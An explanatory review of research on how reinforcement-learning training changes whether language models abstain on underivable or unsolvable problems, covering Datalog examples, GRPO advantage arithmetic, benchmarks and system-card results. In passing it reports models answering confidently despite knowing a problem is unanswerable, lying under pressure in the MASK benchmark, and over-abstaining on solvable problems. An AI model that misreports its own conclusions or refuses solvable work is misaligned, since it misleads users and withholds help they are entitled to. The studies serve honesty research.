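# How reinforcement learning affects whether language models admit that a conclusion cannot be drawn

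## What does it mean for a conclusion not to follow, and how is a model trained to say so?

People increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for deductive reasoning, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Sometimes the premises do not provide enough information to answer a question. A word problem may leave out a price it needs, or a set of rules may not determine whether a statement is true. The correct response is then to say that no conclusion follows, but models often give a confident answer anyway, with a flawed derivation.

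Developers largely use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This has made models much better at finding answers. Whether it also teaches them to recognise when a problem has no answer depends on the training problems and their order, which responses are rewarded, and how often the model succeeds at the start of training. Most of the controlled experiments use open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The leading commercial models are much larger, so the results may not carry over.

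### A goal that follows and a twin that does not

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, illustrate the difference with a pair of tiny problems in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. The facts are p1 and p2, each standing for some statement. There are three rules:

- p3 holds if p1 and p2 hold.
- p4 holds if p3 holds.
- p5 holds if p6 holds.

The question is whether p4 follows. It does, because the facts imply p3 and p3 implies p4. In the twin problem, the middle rule is "p4 holds if p6 holds". The facts still imply p3, but nothing implies p6, so p4 does not follow. The two problems have the same facts, the same number of rules and the same length, so a model has few surface clues to the right verdict.

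Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation that makes all the premises true, so one counterexample is enough to show that the twin does not entail p4. If p1, p2 and p3 are true and everything else is false, every fact and rule of the twin holds, but p4 is false. A conclusion is *derivable* if the allowed rules lead to it step by step from the premises, and *underivable* otherwise. For rules as simple as these, the derivable statements are exactly the entailed ones.

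A *certificate* is evidence for a verdict that a program can check. The certificate for "derivable" is a proof, which here has four lines: p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from both, and p4 follows from p3. The certificate for "underivable" is the closure, a list of everything derivable, which in the twin is p1, p2 and p3. The checker confirms that the goal is not on the list and that no rule, applied to the listed statements, yields anything new. This proves that p4 is underivable, because any derivation of it would need a rule that leads from listed statements to an unlisted one. A closure usually takes more work than a proof because it has to account for every rule, including those a proof could ignore. Bottman and Oblomkov's actual problems are also larger, with 20 statements instead of six.

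In some tasks, only one of the two possible verdicts comes with a proof that can be checked. For example, a single failing input proves that a computer program has a bug, but a program that passes its tests may still have one.

### "Does not follow" and "is false"

In the twin problem, p4 is open rather than false. The premises allow p6 to be true, and if it were, p4 would be true as well. To conclude that p4 is false, a model would need premises that rule it out.

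*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the cases with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The solver first tests the premises alone. If they contradict each other, the solver stops. Otherwise it tests the premises with the claim denied, and then with the claim asserted. If the premises cannot all be true when the claim is denied, they entail it. If they cannot all be true when it is asserted, they refute it. If both combinations are possible, the claim is "possible but not forced", as p4 is in the twin. Without the first test, the solver would certify any claim from contradictory premises, because in classical logic such premises entail everything.

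Datasets do not always distinguish conclusions that the premises refute from conclusions that the premises leave undetermined. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) introduces GraphLI, a logic dataset in which some unanswerable problems lack a premise and others have a negated conclusion. Both kinds carry the label "No", although premises can refute a negated conclusion.

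### Four situations that look alike

If a pizza and a coffee together cost 12 dollars, the pizza could cost 7 dollars or 9, so the premises are *insufficient* to determine its price. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (2026) calls such a task underdetermined, meaning that several incompatible answers satisfy the constraints. Underivable conclusions like p4 belong in this category. If we add that the pizza costs 9 dollars and the coffee 4, no set of prices fits, and the premises are *contradictory*. To make these problems answerable, whoever posed them has to add information to the underdetermined one and withdraw some from the contradictory one.

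In another version of the problem, finding the price takes fifteen linked comparisons. A patient person could compute the answer, but it is *too hard* for a small model. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats solvability and difficulty separately because models often mistake a contradiction for a hard problem. It trains the model to output one tag for a problem with no solution and another for a problem beyond the model's capacity. Its unsolvable problems contain contradictions or blocked solutions, such as a maze with an obstacle at a junction that every route crosses, so results on them provide little evidence about problems with missing information.

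Finally, the model may *lack a fact*, such as what a certain restaurant charged last Tuesday. The answer exists and needs no reasoning, but the model doesn't know it. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, test this with 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the model's training data ended, obscure facts, and values withheld from a supplied document. They contrast these with questions that nobody could answer. However, the withheld values look more like insufficient premises than ignorance, so even a careful benchmark can mix the two situations. Purely deductive tasks avoid the problem of missing facts, because the prompt states everything the answer may depend on.

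Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, use a different classification. They distinguish questions that break a formal rule (such as dividing by zero), questions whose evidence does not determine the answer, and questions that assume something false. They argue against pooling the three because each needs its own method for establishing the correct response and constructing matched pairs, and because altering a model's internal activations has different effects in each case. Pooling is still common. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a study of unsolvable mathematics problems, the grading instructions put "contradictory", "lacks sufficient information" and "cannot be answered" under the label "unsolvable". A model that reports a contradiction when a number is missing therefore gets the same label as one that correctly says the number is missing.

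### Why one score is not enough

On a test with 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable problems, a model that always writes "Unknown" scores 50% without reading any of them. Liu and colleagues include this strategy as a baseline for their other dataset, GraphLA, where it scores 0.500 overall, 1.000 on unanswerable problems and 0.000 on answerable ones. Accuracy on the unanswerable problems alone would be an even worse measure, since this strategy gets all of them right.

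A model can err by asserting a conclusion that does not follow or by abstaining on a problem whose answer it could have found, which is called over-abstention. When the only verdicts are "derivable" and "underivable", a model that ignores the premises and calls a random share *q* of all problems underivable will be right on a share *q* of the underivable problems and 1 − *q* of the derivable ones. These two accuracy rates add up to 1 whatever *q* is, so only a sum above 1 is evidence that the model's verdict responds to the premises.

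Peng and colleagues' results show how misleading it can be to report only how often a model flags unsolvable problems. Before their training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B flagged 85.6% of unsolvable easy mazes but solved 0% of the solvable ones. These two rates don't show whether the model called the solvable mazes unsolvable or drew wrong routes through them. When the answer is a path or a number rather than yes or no, evaluators also need to count how many answerable problems the model abstained on.

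### Honesty as behaviour

Liu and colleagues call a model honest in deduction if it responds only when the premises entail the conclusion and abstains otherwise. This definition depends only on behavior, so anyone with the correct labels can score a model's honesty from its responses.

The definition does not distinguish a dishonest model from an incapable one. One model may lose track of the rules and wrongly compute that p4 follows. Another may represent internally that p4 does not follow and still output that it does. Both errors get the same score, though only the second model, which misreports its own result, is dishonest in the ordinary sense. *Representation Engineering* (2023) likewise divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the distinction, noting that an agent with an inaccurate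 model of the world can report its beliefs faithfully and still say something untrue.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many honesty tests actually measure accuracy. They pressure a model to make a false statement, then ask it neutral questions to establish what it believes about the same point. They count the statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty, so a test that mistakes accuracy for honesty can rank less honest models higher.

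The objection is sound, because a higher score after training may only mean that the model has become better at following rules. But the MASK method is hard to transfer to a new logic problem, where a model may have no stable belief until it has worked through the premises, so behavioural definitions are a practical compromise. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes honesty as declining to answer when knowledge is lacking, without becoming overly conservative. Şenol and colleagues state that they do not use their measure to make claims about inner knowledge. Du and Hu do offer some evidence from inside models, having found signals of impossibility in the activations of models that went on to answer anyway.

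### How training turns scores into behaviour

The most direct way to teach abstention is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on example answers that give derivations for the answerable problems and "Unknown" for the rest. Training raises the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word) in those answers. The model learns to imitate the examples, but training never compares the model's own mistakes with better answers.

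*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, trains a model on its own answers. A program checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Many of the experiments use an algorithm called *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which compares each answer with others to the same problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains GRPO with a group of eight attempts.

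If two of the eight answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus that mean, so it is +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. The change is proportional to the advantage, within limits on how far a single step can move the model.

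The standard form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With *k* correct answers out of *G*, this is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, or √12/8 ≈ 0.433 in the example, and the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. (With the slightly different formula for the standard deviation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), they would be +1.62 and −0.54.)

| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage, correct / wrong | After division |
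|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives relatively more weight to problems the model almost always fails or almost always solves. Bay and Yearick prove that the strength of the whole update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division, and to its square without it. A group with one success in eight therefore produces an update 66% as strong as an evenly split group does in standard GRPO, but only 44% as strong without the division. Liu and colleagues divide, while Bottman and Oblomkov do not, so the same rewards can produce updates of different strengths in their models.

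The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for abstention. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem in that step. The same happens if all eight are right, or if the reward for failure is −1 and all eight fail. The standard deviation is also 0 in these cases, but implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the advantage stays at 0 after division.

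Such groups are common. If *p* is the model's success rate on a problem, the *G* answers are all right or all wrong with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a group of eight, this is under 1% at *p* = 0.5, about 10% at *p* = 0.25, and 66% at *p* = 0.05. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) describes how, when a model is weak, whole groups of answers receive no reward and training has to draw more samples to find any signal. A model that invents a derivation for every underivable problem likewise receives no reward on those problems. It never answers "Unknown", so GRPO has no instance of that answer to reinforce, but SFT can supply one.

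The model does learn from mixed groups, but what it learns depends on the checker. Suppose that on the twin problem four answers say "derivable", two say "underivable" with a correct closure, and two guess "underivable" without one. If the checker scores only the verdict, the mean reward is 0.5 and each guess has an advantage of +0.5, the same as an answer with a correct closure. If the checker also requires the closure, the mean reward is 0.25 and each guess has an advantage of −0.25, the same as an answer with the wrong verdict.

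## How well do released models recognise that a problem has no answer?

Developers train released models with a mix of imitation, human feedback and reinforcement learning, mostly on private data. Tests of the finished models measure how often they invent answers, regardless of the cause. The strongest models of late 2025 recognised most puzzles that had no solution, but they missed most of the contradictions in a set of competition mathematics problems. In an earlier comparison, two open models abstained much less often after reasoning training.

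### Models released in 2026

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a major model, which describes how they tested the model. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the card for Claude Fable 5.2 has a section on impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Anthropic's cards from earlier in 2026 report how its models handled factual questions and false premises.

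Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, so its net accuracy score stayed about the same. In an automated audit, it was also less likely than previous models to invent inputs, which is closer to making up a missing premise than a wrong answer from memory is. When testing another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which it answered confidently despite being unsure.

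These results concern missing facts, so they provide little evidence about unanswerable problems. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compares models' ability to withhold doubtful facts with their ability to recognise unanswerable questions. It uses SelfAware, a collection that mixes answerable questions with ones that nobody can answer. The usual way to make a model abstain is to set a threshold on its uncertainty about its answer, but the study found that recognising unanswerable questions requires a different signal. A model could therefore become better at withholding doubtful facts without becoming better at noticing that a question has no answer.

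Questions with false premises are a closer test of this, because the correct response is to reject the question. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports honesty rates on such questions of 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. But a model often needs outside knowledge to recognise the false premise. For example, it has to know that George Orwell didn't write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* to reject a question about when he wrote it.

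### Unsolvable puzzles and contradictory mathematics

Peng and colleagues built a dataset, UnsolvableQA, that depends much less on factual knowledge. Its test set has 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems. The prompt includes instructions for flagging a problem as unsolvable, so the model does not have to come up with that option itself.

Programs generate the puzzles and check whether each one has a solution, so the labels are very reliable. In Game24, the player combines given numbers to make 24. A program tries every possible expression, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and keeps the sets of numbers that cannot make 24. In other problems, the player must find a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. To make these unsolvable, the generator builds in an obstacle, such as a part with no connection to the rest, and a logic solver confirms that no route exists.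 Similar checks cover the mazes and Hitori, a puzzle about shading repeated numbers in a grid.

The mathematics problems come from the AIME, an American school competition. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a language model, solves an original problem and then plans a contradiction. It can add a condition that conflicts with the others, or change a step of the solution so that the step violates a basic mathematical rule. The new problem keeps the style of the original. DeepSeek-R1 then looks for the contradiction. If it finds none, it receives a description of the planned one and checks again. Problems that it never classified as unsolvable were discarded, and the researchers checked the final test set by hand.

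In one published example, N is the greatest four-digit number for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. Dividing N by 1000 gives a quotient Q and a remainder R, and the task is to find their sum. These conditions give N = 5694, so Q + R = 5 + 694 = 699. An added condition requires N and Q + R to leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but the remainders are 3 and 6. DeepSeek-V3.2-R tested this condition and flagged the problem. A model that never used the condition would have answered 699.

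The table gives the percentage of solvable problems that each model solved, followed by the percentage of unsolvable problems that it flagged.

| Problem | DeepSeek-V3.2-R | GPT-5.1-Low | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | 98.0 / 77.5 | 14.0 / 50.0 | 94.0 / 94.0 |
| Closed route through a network | 83.5 / 94.0 | 8.3 / 82.0 | 100.0 / 98.0 |
| Open route through a network | 84.0 / 96.0 | 50.0 / 86.0 | 100.0 / 90.0 |
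| Hitori | 70.0 / 86.0 | 6.0 / 12.0 | 98.0 / 100.0 |
| Easy maze | 100.0 / 98.9 | 95.0 / 100.0 | 99.0 / 94.6 |
| Hard maze | 98.0 / 98.0 | 86.0 / 94.0 | 96.0 / 91.0 |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 85.0 / 40.3 | 61.7 / 42.5 | 95.0 / 21.2 |

Gemini 3 flagged at least 90% of the unsolvable problems in every puzzle category, but only about 10 of the 47 contradictory AIME problems. Skill at mathematics did not help the models find contradictions. Gemini 3 solved the most AIME problems but flagged the fewest contradictions. GPT-5.1-Low solved the fewest problems and flagged the most contradictions, though only about one more than DeepSeek.

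Part of the gap probably exists because wrong answers are easier to detect in some problems than in others. A false route through a network breaks a rule of the puzzle, so a model that checks its route will find the error. In the AIME example, a model that ignores one condition can do an ordinary calculation and get a plausible result. Models may also have seen the original competition problems in training and followed the familiar solutions. Peng and colleagues did not test either explanation.

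The AIME labels are also weaker than the puzzle labels. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes had information about which contradiction to look for, and agreeing that a contradiction exists is easier than finding it independently. Some contradictions are open to interpretation. A sensible reader of the example might treat the extra condition as a misprint, answer 699 and mention the error, but that response would count as a failure on the test.

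Even so, bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Gemini 3 flagged 90% of the correctly labelled AIME problems and none of the mislabelled ones, about three quarters of the labels would have to be wrong for it to score 21.2%. A manual check should have caught most of those errors.

Detection rates also vary between kinds of puzzle, so the difference is not simply between puzzles and mathematics. Peng and colleagues tested two kinds from outside the main dataset. Gemini 3 flagged 97.0% of the unsolvable sliding-tile puzzles but only 74.0% of the unsolvable zebra puzzles, in which the player works out from clues who owns what. However, it solved only 43.6% of the solvable sliding-tile puzzles, so its high detection rate for that kind could partly reflect a tendency to call hard puzzles unsolvable.

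### Before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much broader collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others are subjective, out of date or missing necessary details.

Four of the datasets cover mathematics and science. The researchers made three of them by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question. One of the resulting questions asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, without giving the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. Deleting so much leaves an obvious gap. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses a subtler method for its linguistic puzzles, removing a single example so that each unanswerable puzzle is otherwise identical to a solvable one.

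The main measure in AbstentionBench is *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out a problem with the question also counts as abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judges whether each response abstains. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time and detected 83% of the abstentions. The human-labelled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge may be less accurate on the longer responses of reasoning models.

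These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Qwen2.5 32B had the best average recall, at 0.71. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion.

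To examine the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 0.46 for DeepSeek's reasoning version of it, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for its reasoning version, s1.1. The average fall was 24 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.81 for the Llama pair and from 0.75 to 0.80 for the Qwen pair. Abstention also worsened on mathematics and science, the subjects on which reasoning training concentrates.

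This comparison is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it may seem, because both reasoning models learned by supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, but trained the Llama version to imitate R1's answers. The s1.1 model also learned from written solutions. Their tendency to answer may come from a teacher model trained with reinforcement learning, or from example solutions that nearly always end in an answer. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.66, the same as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. There is no known version of o1 without reasoning training to compare it with.

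The test procedure may have made the fall look larger. The researchers capped each model's reasoning at 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:" before its response. This follows the method of the model's developers, but it could encourage the model to answer when it would otherwise have asked for the missing information.

Some of the failure reflects models' default behaviour rather than a lack of ability. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) told them to say "I don't know" or ask for clarification. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall much. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can repair a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But if models could not distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions at all, the instruction would have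 made them abstain on more of the answerable ones too.

### Longer reasoning does not bring more abstention

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote responses two to four times as long when a question lacked a necessary premise as when it was well defined. The extra tokens often did not help them identify the gap. Models without reasoning training gave shorter responses and quickly identified the missing premise.

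The reasoning models often noticed the problem early but did not commit to that judgement. They returned to the question repeatedly, guessed at what the user meant and kept writing. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that their two reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

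Long reasoning could be a symptom of this indecision or part of its cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the second possibility by limiting s1.1 to between 512 and 4,096 tokens of reasoning. With more tokens, accuracy rose, while abstention stayed level on one set of school mathematics problems with missing information and fell on another. o1 showed no consistent trend as reasoning effort increased. On science questions with missing context, its recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high, while on school mathematics it stayed at 0.95 or 0.96. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning during training improves abstention, which suggests that long reasoning is at least partly a cause.

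### Which stage of training is responsible?

The Tülu 3 developers released a copy of their models after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. They started from Llama 3.1 and applied supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. They finished with RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The table shows Kirichenko and colleagues' measurements of accuracy on answerable questions, followed by abstention recall.

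| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.49 |
| After SFT | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.57 |
| After DPO | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.67 |
| After RLVR | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.66 |

Reinforcement learning lowered recall by 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers makes models worse at handling uncertain questions. These declines fit that explanation, but they are far smaller than those in the other two reasoning models and did not undo the gains from DPO.

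On questions whose context lacks necessary information, the 8-billion-parameter model's recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. This drop is not visible in the averages, but it is more relevant here because this category is the closest to underivable conclusions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning examples included few such questions. If so, a model can learn to answer even when information is missing because its training examples nearly always give an answer.

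Even the Tülu comparison cannot show the cause, because each stage changed the training problems, the algorithm and the goal together. The small fall after RLVR could come from the reward, a lack of unanswerable problems or the additional training itself. Comparisons between companies' models are even harder to interpret because the models also differ in size, original training data and many undisclosed choices. To separate these influences, researchers have to train copies of the same starting model and change one factor at a time.

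## What happens when training contains no unanswerable problems, and when some are added?

Most collections of training problems for reasoning models contain only problems with a known answer, so reinforcement learning on them normally never rewards "I don't know". In one controlled experiment, such training made four small models abstain even less often. Replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones made most of the models abstain more often than they had before training. In a second experiment, however, models became better at flagging unsolvable problems without seeing any in training.

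### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident falsehoods partly to the way tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of guessing each answer correctly, guessing on 100 problems scores about 5 points and produces about 95 errors, while abstaining scores 0 and produces none. If the model has no chance of being right, both score 0, so guessing never lowers its expected score.

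Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. Their later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

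The argument is mainly about tests, but a typical reward in reinforcement learning has the same form. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard problem: one lucky correct answer, five wrong answers and two of "I don't know". The correct answer then has an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven have −0.125 each, so training discourages abstaining exactly as much as a wrong answer. But the six answers, including the correct one, have an average advantage of about +0.04, so on balance training moves the model from abstaining towards answering.

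One remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and abstaining scores zero, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the 5% guess has an expected score of −2.8.

The argument depends on the assumption that some answer to the question would score a point. In a logic task that accepts "underivable" as a verdict, that verdict earns the point whenever it is true, so the same grading rewards honesty. The effect of a right-or-wrong reward therefore depends on whether the training set includes problems for which "underivable" is the correct answer.

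### Training on solvable problems alone

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models (three Qwen2.5 and one Llama, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on 40,007 competition mathematics problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO uses a second network to predict the reward an answer should get, so it does not need to compare a group of answers as GRPO does.

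Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. In standard training, a correct answer scored 1, but abstaining scored 0, the same as a wrong answer.

On 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, a human-labelled collection, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 0.30 before training to 0.08 afterwards. Abstention fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions, and no model ended above 0.16 on any set. AbstentionBench found much smaller falls, of 0.01 to 0.02, after the last stage of Tülu's training.

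The "hallucination tax" in the title refers to this loss of abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already failed to abstain on 70% of the UMWP problems before training, so reinforcement learning worsened an existing failure. The scoring is also strict, counting only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final answer box as abstention. A response that explained what was missing but boxed a conditional answer would count as a failure.

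GRPO can leave models in a similar state. In *UCPO* (2026), which proposes a reward for expressing uncertainty, models trained with standard GRPO never abstained correctly on any of the selected AbstentionBench datasets. This result measures correct abstention after training, not how much it changed during training.

### Making a tenth of the problems unanswerable

Song and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems, about 4,000, with unanswerable versions. On these, "I don't know" scored 1 and any other answer scored 0. The algorithm, the number of steps and the reward for solvable problems stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new problems and their reward. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

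| Test | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| *Abstention on unanswerable problems* | | |
| UMWP | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| New problems made like the training ones | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| *Accuracy on solvable problems* | | |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| MATH-500 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Minerva (undergraduate problems) | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| AMC 2023 (school competition) | 0.57 | 0.50 |

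The model abstained far more often than it had before any training, but it lost some accuracy. On GSM8K, it solved about 66 fewer of the 1,320 problems. The published scores do not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so over-abstention could explain all of that loss or very little of it. The larger fall on AMC 2023, 0.07, is less certain because it amounts to only about three of that test's 40 problems.

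When only 1% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average abstention rate across the three test sets stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas 10%, 30% and 50% all raised it above 0.8. The 1% mixture may have rewarded abstention too rarely. Each training step used 1,024 responses, one per problem, so only about ten were to unanswerable problems. If the model abstained on three in ten of those, as it did on UMWP, about three responses per step would earn a reward for abstaining, compared with about 31 with a 10% mixture.

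Adding more unanswerable problems eventually reduced some models' accuracy on solvable ones. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training reached an abstention rate of about 0.8 when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and 0.95 at 30% or 50%. Its average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 0.55 with no unanswerable problems to 0.45 at 50%. The best share also varies with the starting model, since 10% had little effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

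### Five ways to break a problem

OpenAI's model o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems by altering solvable ones. It could choose among five methods, or decline if none suited the problem:

- **Deleting key information.** A runner's parents pay 10 dollars for the first kilometre and double the amount for each further one, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race.
- **Making key information ambiguous.** Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20.
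- **Adding an unrealistic condition.** A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes.
- **Asking about an unrelated object.** Brittany, Alex and Jamy share some marbles, and the question is how many Johnson has.
- **Deleting the question.** The problem about two sisters' ages ends with "How?"

Only the first two of the five methods clearly produce problems that resemble underivable conclusions. A model can spot a question that ends in "How?" without doing any mathematics. The large gain on UMWP, which people labelled, suggests that the models learned more than the quirks of o3-mini's writing. But the five methods come from the work that introduced UMWP, so the test probably contains the same kinds of defect as the training data.

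Some of the altered problems were faulty. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations correct, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but they disagreed often enough to show that even experts find it hard to tell whether an olympiad problem still has an answer.

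If the 86.93% figure holds for the whole set, about 500 of the 4,000 unanswerable training problems were defective. Where such a problem still had an answer, training rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" and not for solving it. This would encourage the model to abstain too often and may explain part of the lost accuracy. The reported gains do not depend on these labels, because people checked the test problems.

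The reward also checks only the verdict, so a response can earn full marks even if its reason is false. This happened in an example that Song and colleagues publish as a success. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The original problem said that the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. When that condition was removed, the model from standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained on the mixture replied "I don't know", saying that infinitely many combinations would fit. That verdict is correct, but only four sets of consecutive positive integers fit, and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40.

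Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) address this in *Abstain-R1* by also rewarding the explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same collection, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model earned 0.3 points for a bare "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. It lost 1 point for saying "I don't know" to a solvable problem. A second language model judged the explanations, which is a weaker check than a certificate. The model also learned from written examples of abstention before the reinforcement learning, so its overall improvement does not show what the reward alone achieved.

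### Separating the data from the penalty

Penalizing false abstention discourages a model from declining to answer, while training on unanswerable problems encourages it to decline. Peng and colleagues, whose dataset of unsolvable puzzles and contradictory mathematics appeared earlier, tested each with and without the other. They used GRPO with groups of 12 to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models could decline by answering either "unsolvable" or "Beyond my capabilities".

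The reward is the sum of three terms. The accuracy term gives 1 for solving a solvable problem and 0 for a wrong answer. The detection term gives 1 for correctly calling a problem unsolvable, and its optional penalty subtracts 0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable.

The calibration term applies only to the response "Beyond my capabilities". It is proportional to τ − β, where β is the share of the group's responses that are correct and τ is a target that rises from 0.4 towards 1 during training. At the start, if 3 of 12 responses are correct, τ − β is 0.4 − 0.25 = +0.15, and giving up receives a small reward. If 9 are correct, τ − β is −0.35, and giving up receives a penalty.

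Peng and colleagues justify the penalty with a calculation. Let *b* be the model's belief that a problem is unsolvable, and let ε be its chance of solving the problem if a solution exists. On average, an attempt earns (1 − *b*)ε, while calling the problem unsolvable earns *b* without the penalty and *b* − 0.5(1 − *b*) with it. For a weak model with ε = 0.1 and no penalty, "unsolvable" becomes the better choice once *b* exceeds 0.09, so a slight suspicion is enough to make the model give up. The penalty raises that threshold to 0.375.

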